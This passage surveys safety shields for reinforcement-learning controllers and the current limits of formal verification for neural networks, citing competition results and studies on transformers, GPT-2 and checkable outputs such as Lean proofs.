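Other shields allow an action only if a backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, would remain available afterwards. They predict what happens if the system takes the proposed action and then switches to the backup. The whole prediction must be safe and end in a state where the system can stay safe indefinitely. If a later proposal fails this check, the system carries out the backup that the previous check confirmed.

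### Why shields block safe actions

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary queue at v = 20 m/s. It needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, where a is its deceleration in m/s². If it can brake at 8 m/s², it needs 400/16 = 25 metres. A shield designed for 4 m/s² requires 50 metres, so at a gap of 40 metres it makes the car brake, even though the car could travel another 15 metres before it had to.

Braking at 4 m/s² over those 50 metres takes 5 seconds. Driving on for 25 metres and then braking at 8 m/s² takes 1.25 + 2.5 = 3.75 seconds. The shield therefore adds 1.25 seconds to every stop, all of it due to conservatism. Waiting until the gap is only 20 metres saves more time, but it is an unsafe shortcut because the car hits the queue at 9 m/s unless the queue has moved off.

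The 50-metre requirement can come from several different faults:

- **A pessimistic model.** The engineers may have underestimated the brakes. Better measurements would then reduce the loss. If the road is sometimes so wet that the car really can brake only at 4 m/s², the requirement is correct and the lost time is part of the price of safety.
- **A weak backup.** The model may contain the right figure of 8 m/s² while the backup manoeuvre brakes at only 4 m/s². A stronger backup, or one that can also change lanes, would make more actions provably safe.

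A coarse abstraction, which groups many states together, has a similar effect. Suppose the shield records speed in steps of 5 m/s and distance in steps of 10 metres. A speed of 20 m/s falls in the range from 20 to 25 m/s, so the shield has to allow for 25 m/s, which requires 39 metres to stop. This rounds up to 40 metres, so the shield makes the car brake at any smaller gap, although 25 metres is enough at 20 m/s. Smaller steps reduce this excess caution but require many more cells.

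A strict risk threshold can also block useful actions. Suppose the car brakes at 8 m/s² on 99% of approaches and at 4 m/s² on the other 1%, which are icy. Continuing at 20 m/s once the gap falls below 50 metres then carries a 1% risk of a crash. A shield with a 2% threshold allows this, while one with a 0.1% threshold blocks it. Whether the stricter shield is too cautious depends on how much risk the designer was willing to accept.

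A fixed backup may also undo useful progress each time it takes over. Pranger and Könighofer cite 2024 work by Banerjee and colleagues that addresses this by replacing the fixed backup with a planner, which looks for a safe manoeuvre that also makes progress on the task.

### Replacing, projecting or masking actions

The reward also depends on what a shield does when it blocks an action. Krasowski and colleagues compare three options. Action replacement substitutes a different safe action, chosen at random or by a failsafe controller. Action projection substitutes the safe action closest to the proposed one. Action masking lets the controller choose only from provably safe actions.

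Krasowski and colleagues compared controllers on two tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and holding a quadrotor at a fixed point while disturbances push it around a vertical plane. They trained the controllers with five common reinforcement-learning algorithms, with and without shields, ten times for each configuration. All the shields used the same set of provably safe states, so the differences between them come from how they intervene.

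The shielded controllers never violated the safety rule, even during training, while the unshielded ones still violated it after training had converged. On the quadrotor, the harder of the two tasks, replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking and intervened much less often.

Projection probably did worse because it picks actions at the edge of the allowed set. Krasowski and colleagues found that this often left very few safe actions at the next step, and that small numerical errors could leave the projection without a solution. Fisac and colleagues argued in 2019 that steering as far as possible from danger works better than projection in uncertain real environments.

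Masking had a different weakness. For continuous actions, it required the allowed set to be a box with the same centre as the full range. If actions run from −1 to 1 and those from −0.2 to 1 are provably safe, the largest such box runs from −0.2 to 0.2, so the mask blocks two thirds of the provably safe actions.

Krasowski and colleagues also tried subtracting a small amount of reward whenever the shield changed an action, which teaches the controller to propose safe actions itself. With this penalty, controllers shielded by either replacement or projection earned more reward than the average unshielded controller. That average is a weak baseline, because TD3 learned much faster without a shield than the other four algorithms did.

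The tasks also favour shields. In both, the controller gets the most reward by staying near its target, which is inside the safe set, so safety and reward hardly conflict. A racing car that gains time by passing close to a barrier would be a harder test.

### A strict rule and a permissive one

The same safety rule can give a useful shield or a nearly useless one. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) tests shields for agents that each try to reach their own target on a small grid. Two agents must never occupy the same cell. They cannot communicate, and each sees only the cells within a certain distance and the rough direction of its target. Each agent's shield must therefore allow only actions that are safe alongside any action the other shields allow.

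Yang and Yoshida compared a strict shield with a permissive one. The strict shield does not distinguish between the situations the agents might be in, so it allows only actions that are safe in all of them, which often means staying put. The permissive shield has a separate case for each combination of observations. The table shows how often all the agents reached their targets on a 4×4 grid with nine obstacles when they chose randomly among the allowed actions.

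| Agents | Viewing distance | No shield | Strict shield | Permissive shield | Permissive shield ran out of safe actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 cells | 27.3% | 5.1% | 92.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 cells | 27.3% | 4.6% | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 3.1% | 0.9% | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 3.1% | 0.6% | 25.6% | 41.4% |

Without a shield, two agents collided in 73% of runs and three agents in 97%. Either shield prevented every collision. For two agents that can see two cells, neither shield ran out of safe actions, so the strict shield's 88-point deficit is due entirely to excess caution.

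The comparison is less clear when the agents see little. In those cases, the permissive shield sometimes let them reach situations where it could not guarantee that any action was safe. The strict shield never did, so some of its caution was useful. A better permissive shield would block the earlier actions that lead to these situations.

Training did not make up for the actions the strict shield blocked. On a 3×3 grid with two agents, controllers trained under the strict shield reached their targets only slightly more often than random controllers under the same shield. With the permissive shield, trained controllers had high success rates and no collisions, whether Yang and Yoshida applied the shield during training or only afterwards.

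### Tasks in which shields help

Pranger and Könighofer found that shields sped up learning on two grid tasks. In one, the agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava and has a 10% chance of slipping towards one side. With risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. Unshielded agents eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in. In the other task, an opponent patrols the grid and the shield allows no risk of capture. The shielded agents soon reached the goal reliably, while the unshielded ones never learned to avoid the opponent.

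Pranger and Könighofer computed the shields from an exact model of each grid, while the unshielded agents had to learn the same facts by trial and error. The results therefore reflect the value of knowing the model as well as of shielding.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did without an exact model. Their learner has only a fixed set of past data and cannot try anything out. The shield also needs to know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, but it estimates the probabilities from the data. Around each estimate it leaves a margin of

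η = √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)),

where N is the number of times the action appears in the data in that state, and δ is the permitted chance that the margin is too small. The shield then uses the worst probabilities within the margins.

Suppose an action led directly to an unsafe state in 5% of 100 trials, and δ = 0.001. The margin is 19.5 points, so the true risk might be as high as 24.5%, and a shield with a 20% threshold blocks the action. With 10,000 trials, the margin is about 2 points and the worst case is 7%, so the shield allows the action. With little data, the shield is therefore more conservative, but an unshielded learner is also more likely to misjudge which actions are good.

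Galesloot and colleagues added their shield to two existing learning methods and repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four tasks. With little data, the shielded versions generally performed better, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. In the largest task, a simplified Pacman game with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. With plenty of data, the shielded and unshielded versions performed about equally well.

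With little data on a task that requires crossing a slippery grid with holes, the shielded methods produced controllers that stayed safe but never reached the goal. The unshielded controllers did not reach it either, and they also fell into holes. The shield's caution did not reduce performance here because there was too little data to learn the route even without a shield.

Fixed thresholds remain a problem because the margins shrink as the dataset grows, so the same threshold allows riskier actions. Galesloot and colleagues chose thresholds that suited small datasets, and on some tasks the shielded starting controller then earned less reward with larger datasets.

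In *PROSH*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) tested a shield called ProSh on six simulated robot tasks with continuous movement. ProSh limits the expected total cost of violations instead of forbidding them all. It has no model of the robot and relies on a critic, a network that learns to estimate the lowest violation cost still achievable after each action. They compared it with five other learners designed to respect the same limit, using three training runs each.

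On a running robot with a speed limit, ProSh stayed within the cost limit and earned more reward than three of its five rivals. In the two tasks that involve driving to a goal past hazards, CPO and FOCOPS earned more than ProSh but exceeded the cost limit, so unsafe shortcuts may explain their lead. On a one-legged hopping robot, however, the rival PPO-Saute stayed within the limit and still earned more than ProSh. The need to stay within the limit cannot explain that difference, so ProSh must have lost reward there because it was too cautious or learned less well.

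### When can a shield preserve the best reward?

The simplest case is a rule that the system must never enter an unsafe state. If a shield allows every safe action, it never blocks a controller that always obeys the rule, so the best safe controller remains available and J_shield equals J_safe. This also holds if the shield blocks some safe actions, as long as at least one best safe controller never takes them. An algorithm guaranteed to find the best available controller then loses nothing in the long run compared with the best safe controller, but deep reinforcement learning usually has no such guarantee.

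This condition is hard to meet because pessimistic models, coarse abstractions, weak backups and strict thresholds can all remove actions that the best safe controller needs. Theorems for more general requirements need additional assumptions.

**Requirements to keep reaching a goal.** *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) studies dynamic shields that also make the system do something repeatedly, such as return to a charger. Each time a robot passes up an action that leads towards the charger, the shield raises that action's probability by an amount proportional to a setting γ. If the action starts with a probability of 0.05 and γ = 0.01, then after ten missed chances the shield adds 0.1 and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, which gives the action a probability of about 0.14.

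Anand and colleagues prove that a user can bring the discounted reward under this shield, which gives later rewards less weight, as close as desired to that of the original controller by setting γ and a cut-off for very small probabilities low enough. The theorem assumes that the robot can still meet the whole requirement from every state, which leaves no unsafe actions to block. The theorem therefore does not account for any reward already lost by making the system safe.

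For average reward over unlimited time, the robot must also be able to get from every state to every other. Otherwise, a trip to the charger might permanently cut it off from its best source of reward. A small γ also has the practical drawback of making visits rare. In tests on 383 grids, raising γ produced more visits and less reward, especially when the places to visit were far from the rewards.

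**Limits on expected cost.** A shield that blocks each risky action separately can lose reward even when its risk estimates are exact. In a simplified version of an example from the ProSh paper, one action has a reward of 1 and a violation cost of 1, another has a reward and cost of 0, and the expected cost may be at most 0.5. A classic shield blocks the risky action, which leaves a reward of 0. Choosing between the actions with a coin flip also respects the limit and earns 0.5 on average.

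ProSh allows such mixtures by giving the controller a cost budget to divide among its possible actions. If the expected cost of a proposed mixture exceeds the budget, the shield adds just enough of the safest known action to meet it. In a deterministic environment, the resulting set of controllers includes one that achieves as much reward as the best controller within the cost limit, as long as the starting budget is raised slightly to allow for errors in the critic. This increase shrinks to zero as the critic becomes exact.

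If the critic's error is at most Δ and each step's cost counts γ_c times as much as the previous step's, the total cost may exceed the starting budget by up to 2Δ/(1 − γ_c). With γ_c = 0.99, an error of only 0.1 allows an excess of up to 20, while the cost limit in most of the robot tests was 10. The cost bound covers random environments, but the reward theorem does not.

**Limits on the probability of a violation.** *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the budget idea to random systems whose exact probabilities are unknown. A run starts with a risk budget p, the highest acceptable probability of a violation. At each step, the controller chooses an action and assigns a remaining budget to every possible next state. The shield allows the choice if the expected remaining budget, under the worst probabilities consistent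 with the model, is no larger than the current budget. The controller can therefore use its budget on one valuable shortcut, but it cannot take the same risk repeatedly, as it could with a fixed threshold for each action.

They prove that for every controller that meets the safety requirement throughout the set of possible models, the shield allows one whose reward is lower by at most 2Bε, where

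ε = e / (e + p − β).

B bounds the size of the total reward, β is the shield's upper bound on the lowest achievable risk from the starting state, and e is the largest error in such bounds over all states. With p = 0.10, β = 0.06 and e = 0.001, ε is 0.024 and the loss is at most 5% of B. If the bounds are exact, the loss is zero. If e is 0.04, the permitted loss is as large as B, so the theorem is almost useless.

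Three further assumptions are necessary:

- The shield must work with a finite number of abstract states.
- β must be strictly below p, so that the controller has some risk to spare.
- Each possible sequence of abstract states and actions must correspond to only one sequence of real states.

The last assumption holds if the shield uses the real states, but it fails if the shield uses a coarse grid over a system with continuous random disturbances, because many different paths pass through the same cells.

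When the shield learns its model from samples, the permitted loss also includes a term for the model's error. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested such shields on media streaming, a grid world and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With few samples, the shields kept violations well below the limit but earned less reward, and for one version of Pacman the smallest sample sizes produced no valid shield. With more samples, the reward approached that of a shield built from the exact model. Shields built as if the estimates were exact often earned high rewards from fewer samples but frequently broke the safety requirement, so part of their advantage came from unsafe behavior.

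## Which model sizes and tasks are still beyond verification?

The comparisons so far cover only tasks for which someone has built a verified network. No verified system exists for most of what large AI models do, so a user who requires a proof must give up the whole task, not just some accuracy. Verifiers have proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the available guarantees cover one layer at a time or rely partly on spot checks. Most closed-loop proofs concern systems with 12 or fewer state variables.

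### What verifiers solve in competition

VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural-network verifiers, is a good guide to what current tools can handle. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool solves the task by proving the property or finding a counterexample. It earns 10 points for each task it solves and loses 150 for a wrong answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. The table shows its results on the largest networks and on some smaller ones that were harder to verify.

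| Networks | Largest size (parameters) | Property | Proved | Counterexample found | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 for ImageNet | 138 million | label survives changes to between one and all pixels | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Road-image generators | 68 million | picture shows a vehicle at about the requested distance | 8 | 12 | 21 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 67 million | output stays on one side of a given number | 20 | 12 | 32 |
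| Database and video-streaming networks | 37 million | errors stay small, or a larger input gives a larger output | 194 | 0 | 194 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 3.8 million | label survives small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | label survives small pixel changes | 139 | 38 | 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 1.8 million | label survives small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 45 |
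| Vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 76,000 | label survives pixel changes of 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 200 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The lattice networks have only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the input region into small pieces and check each one. VGG-16 has 150,528 inputs, but some of its 18 tasks change only a single pixel. The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller than VGG-16, yet more than a third of their tasks remained unsolved. That share is high partly because the α,β-CROWN team left out pictures that an attack could break or that a quick CROWN-type method could prove.

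Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, but this result is doubtful. The benchmark contains almost no pictures with known counterexamples, so it is unlikely to expose a false proof, and the organisers penalised ACT for 10 answers on other benchmarks.

Even modest increases in size can defeat a verifier. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen trained CNN7 and a wider version of it with MTL-IBP and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per picture. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the results were:

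| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Pictures on which the verifier ran out of time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider CNN7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The standard CNN7 beats AD-CERT by about 1 point of certified accuracy and 4 points of clean accuracy. The wider network has higher clean accuracy than CNN7 but lower certified accuracy. These results don't show which of the two is more robust, because the verifier did not finish on some images. If each network is robust on all of its unfinished images, the wider network's true robust accuracy is 74.6% and CNN7's is 72.6%.

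### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The largest networks in the verification competition have not grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same VGG-16 network used since 2022 and the same two vision transformers used since 2023. But more tools can now attempt them. The VGG-16, vision transformer and traffic sign benchmarks all moved up from the secondary track to the main track, which requires votes from at least half of the participants. The main track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24, and the number of ranked tools rose from 7 to 13.

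α,β-CROWN won both years, with 2,575 tasks solved in 2025. The rise to 3,164 doesn't measure progress, because the set of tasks also grew. The organisers suggest adding benchmarks designed for comparisons between years.

The 2026 competition also introduced a new property format that can describe several networks at once or several runs of the same network. The organisers tightened the rules for counterexamples because they had found in 2025 that rounding could make the same input violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. A counterexample must now violate the property exactly, on a fixed reference set-up, before it can overturn another tool's proof.

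The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, was new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It solved 3,108 tasks, only 56 fewer than the winner, and received no penalties.

### Why transformers are difficult

A transformer's attention layers replace each token (a piece of the input, such as a word fragment or a patch of a picture) with a weighted average of all the tokens, using weights that depend on the tokens themselves:

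Att(x) = softmax(x W_Q W_Kᵀ xᵀ / √d) x W_V

Each row of x represents a token as d numbers, and training determines the matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

A small example shows why no Lipschitz constant covers all inputs. Suppose there are three tokens, each a single number, with values 0, 10 and −10, and every matrix is the number 1. The first token's scores are its products with all three tokens. These products are all 0, so the weights are equal and the output is the average, 0. If the first token moves to 0.1, its scores with the other two become 1 and −1, the weights shift towards the token at 10, and the output rises to about 5.8. The layer has amplified the change 58 times. If the other tokens are at 100 and −100, moving the first by 0.01 changes the output by about 57.5, which is 5,750 times as much. The amplification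 grows without limit as the other two tokens move further from 0.

Standard attention amplifies input changes by a finite factor within any bounded region, so a verifier that works on one neighbourhood at a time can still bound a small transformer. A Lipschitz network needs one constant that holds for all inputs, so it requires a different kind of attention. Brau and colleagues describe a version that scores tokens by the squared distance between them, though its bound gets worse as the input gets longer. LipsFormer uses a scaled cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between tokens. It also replaces layer normalisation, a standard rescaling step whose amplification grows without limit as a token's values become nearly equal. Brau and colleagues think these designs are more useful for stabilising training than for certification.

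For verification, the α,β-CROWN team cut the competition's transformers to two or three layers with three attention heads each and replaced layer normalisation with a simpler alternative. Their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 59.78% and 62.21%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network, and the verifier still left 77 of the 200 tasks unsolved at a radius of 1/255.

### What has been certified for text

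Text has no obvious equivalent of a small pixel change, but one option is to count edits. Turning "cat" into "cart" takes one insertion, which changes the length of the text, so an ordinary ℓ2 or ℓ∞ radius does not apply. Brau and colleagues describe a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that bounds how much each layer of a text classifier can amplify such edits. A single run then gives a number of edits that cannot change the label.

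A second option is to use a language model to turn sentences into lists of numbers and verify only a small classifier that reads those numbers. The competition's safeNLP benchmark does this for two tasks, recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is human and recognising medical queries. Its designers reworded each sentence in several ways, converted each version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around them. The classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, should give the right label everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A proof doesn't cover the language model, so a new rewording may land outside the box. A counterexample may also be a point that no real sentence produces.

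Ladner and Althoff (2026) state in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers do not yet scale to full language models. They studied simpler networks that stand in for parts of GPT-2 and similar models. Researchers use these stand-ins because their active features are easier to interpret. Ladner and Althoff aimed to prove that a stand-in stays close to the original when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. A full proof would follow the set of all altered sentences through every layer. Instead, they recorded the values that a sample of altered sentences produced at each layer and built a convex set around those values, so each proof covers only one layer and a set based on samples.

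Training for verification reduced the largest provable difference between GPT-2 and one stand-in by about 90%. However, only two or three of the 20 features most active on the original sentence provably stayed among the most active.

Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases. The model is not robust in those cases, so even a stronger verifier could not certify that it is. Some of these changes may be appropriate, since a different word can call for a different continuation. It is therefore often unclear what a robustness proof for language should require.

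*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds the next-token prediction of the whole 124-million-parameter GPT-2. It certified 40% of 50 samples at a radius of 0.002. The bounds include a safety factor of 2 because a factor of 1.5, which certified 54%, produced some false certificates. None appeared in 450 checks with the larger factor on GPT-2 and a smaller model. These checks are good evidence that the bounds usually hold, but they aren't a proof.

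The leading models at the end of 2026 write complex software, as Vibecheck shows. No comparable proof covers their behaviour.

### Controllers and aircraft

For controllers, the number of state variables is the main limit. The competition's stability benchmark uses a planar quadrotor with six variables and networks with only 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 tasks, but no other tool proved any. A benchmark for safety certificates has between two and six variables. Outside the competition, Shi and colleagues proved stability for a quadrotor with eight variables, and Wu and colleagues proved that one with 12 variables would fly safely for 0.3 seconds. Shen and Chou bounded the motion of a larger system, six linked quadrotors, for 100 steps.

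A camera adds thousands of inputs. To verify an aircraft-taxiing controller that steers by camera, researchers put a second network in front of it that generates the camera picture from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two values for variations in the surroundings. The combined network has only those four inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved all 60 tasks. The proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce, so they may not hold for a real taxiway in fog.

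The best-known verification benchmark, ACAS Xu, also comes from aviation. Its 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, use five inputs to advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The first attempts to verify them took up to several days per property, and some did not finish. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 tasks within a limit of 116 seconds per task. But for 47 of the tasks, about a quarter, the tools found counterexamples, which means the property does not hold. In a new benchmark that tests whether the networks respond monotonically to their inputs, four tools found counterexamples to all 50 properties.

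Collins Aerospace contributed a benchmark of three networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last, and describes them as a realistic case for future avionics. It wants closer contact with verification researchers because aviation authorities require high-assurance methods for safety-critical functions. α,β-CROWN proved 45 of the benchmark's 62 properties and refuted the other 17. Solving the benchmark does not mean the networks are ready for service, and the results do not measure how much accuracy an airline or a regulator would give up for a proof.

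### Does a certificate make a classifier secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security and may even harm it. A certificate shows only that the label is stable, though papers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The certified image may itself be the product of an attack, so Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate does not show whether someone has tampered with the input.

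This is right, but a certificate can still rule out a successful attack if the attacker's limit is known. Suppose an attacker can move a picture by at most 0.3, and the picture that arrives has a certified radius of 0.5. The original picture lies within that radius, so it must have the same label, and the attack cannot have changed it. If the attacker can move the picture by 0.9, the original may lie outside the radius and have a different label. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether real attackers stay within the limit.

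Cullen and colleagues list rotations, hidden behaviours planted during training and theft of the model among the attacks that the usual certificates leave out. They worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" will drop other protections. Published certificates can also help attackers, because they show the distance around a picture within which searching is pointless. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

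A proof that covers only small pixel changes may give the user little in return for the lost accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, AD-CERT makes about 250 more mistakes per 1,000 ordinary pictures than the adversarially trained CNN7, and the two networks do about equally well under attack. With AD-CERT, the user gets proof that no attack within that radius, including future ones, can change some of the predictions. That may be worth the large loss of accuracy if attackers are persistent and the system can hand uncertified pictures to a person.

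Proofs can cover more than pixel noise. For ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, a property can cover a whole range of encounters between aircraft. One of the Collins Aerospace properties requires a component's estimated life to move in the right direction when certain sensor readings change. An engineer might reasonably accept some loss of accuracy for guarantees like these.

The reply is weaker for vision, because the camera movements tested are tiny. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark covers real camera movements instead of arbitrary pixel changes, but these are shifts of around a hundredth of a millimetre or rotations of around 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the benchmark's 100 tasks, 93 of them with a proof.

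### Checking the answer instead of the model

A user who can check each answer needs no guarantee about the model that produced it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, an unverified model. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step against fixed logical rules. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). People still had to check that the formal statement matched the Riemann hypothesis, but they did not have to rely on Claude being correct.

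This approach avoids the losses described so far. The model can be any size and needs no special training, and a wrong proof wastes only the time spent producing and rejecting it. However, the model may never find an answer that passes.

Checking each output works when people can state exactly what counts as a correct answer and a computer can test it. Mathematical proofs qualify, as do programs that come with a formal specification and a proof that they meet it. Another example is a network in the competition that predicts settings for a power grid. The benchmark task is to prove that, over a range of demand, its predictions never break the grid's limits by more than a tolerance. An operator could instead check each prediction against the limits in the engineers' model and use a conventional solver if it fails.

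Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but the competition has no independent check when a tool reports that a property holds. Vibecheck's clean record therefore does not establish that all its proofs are correct. In the longer term, the organisers want to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

Most actions in the physical or social world are still beyond verification. A shield, which checks a robot's proposed actions, needs a model of what will happen next, and such models exist mainly for simple, well-understood systems. For a task such as negotiating a contract or running a company's customer service, nobody can write down all the acceptable outcomes, and the outcome depends on how other people respond. Checking the result afterward often doesn't help, because a signed contract or a sent message is hard to take back. Engineers can still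 check narrow rules, such as whether an AI agent emails only approved addresses, but they have no formal test of whether the emails are honest or sensible.
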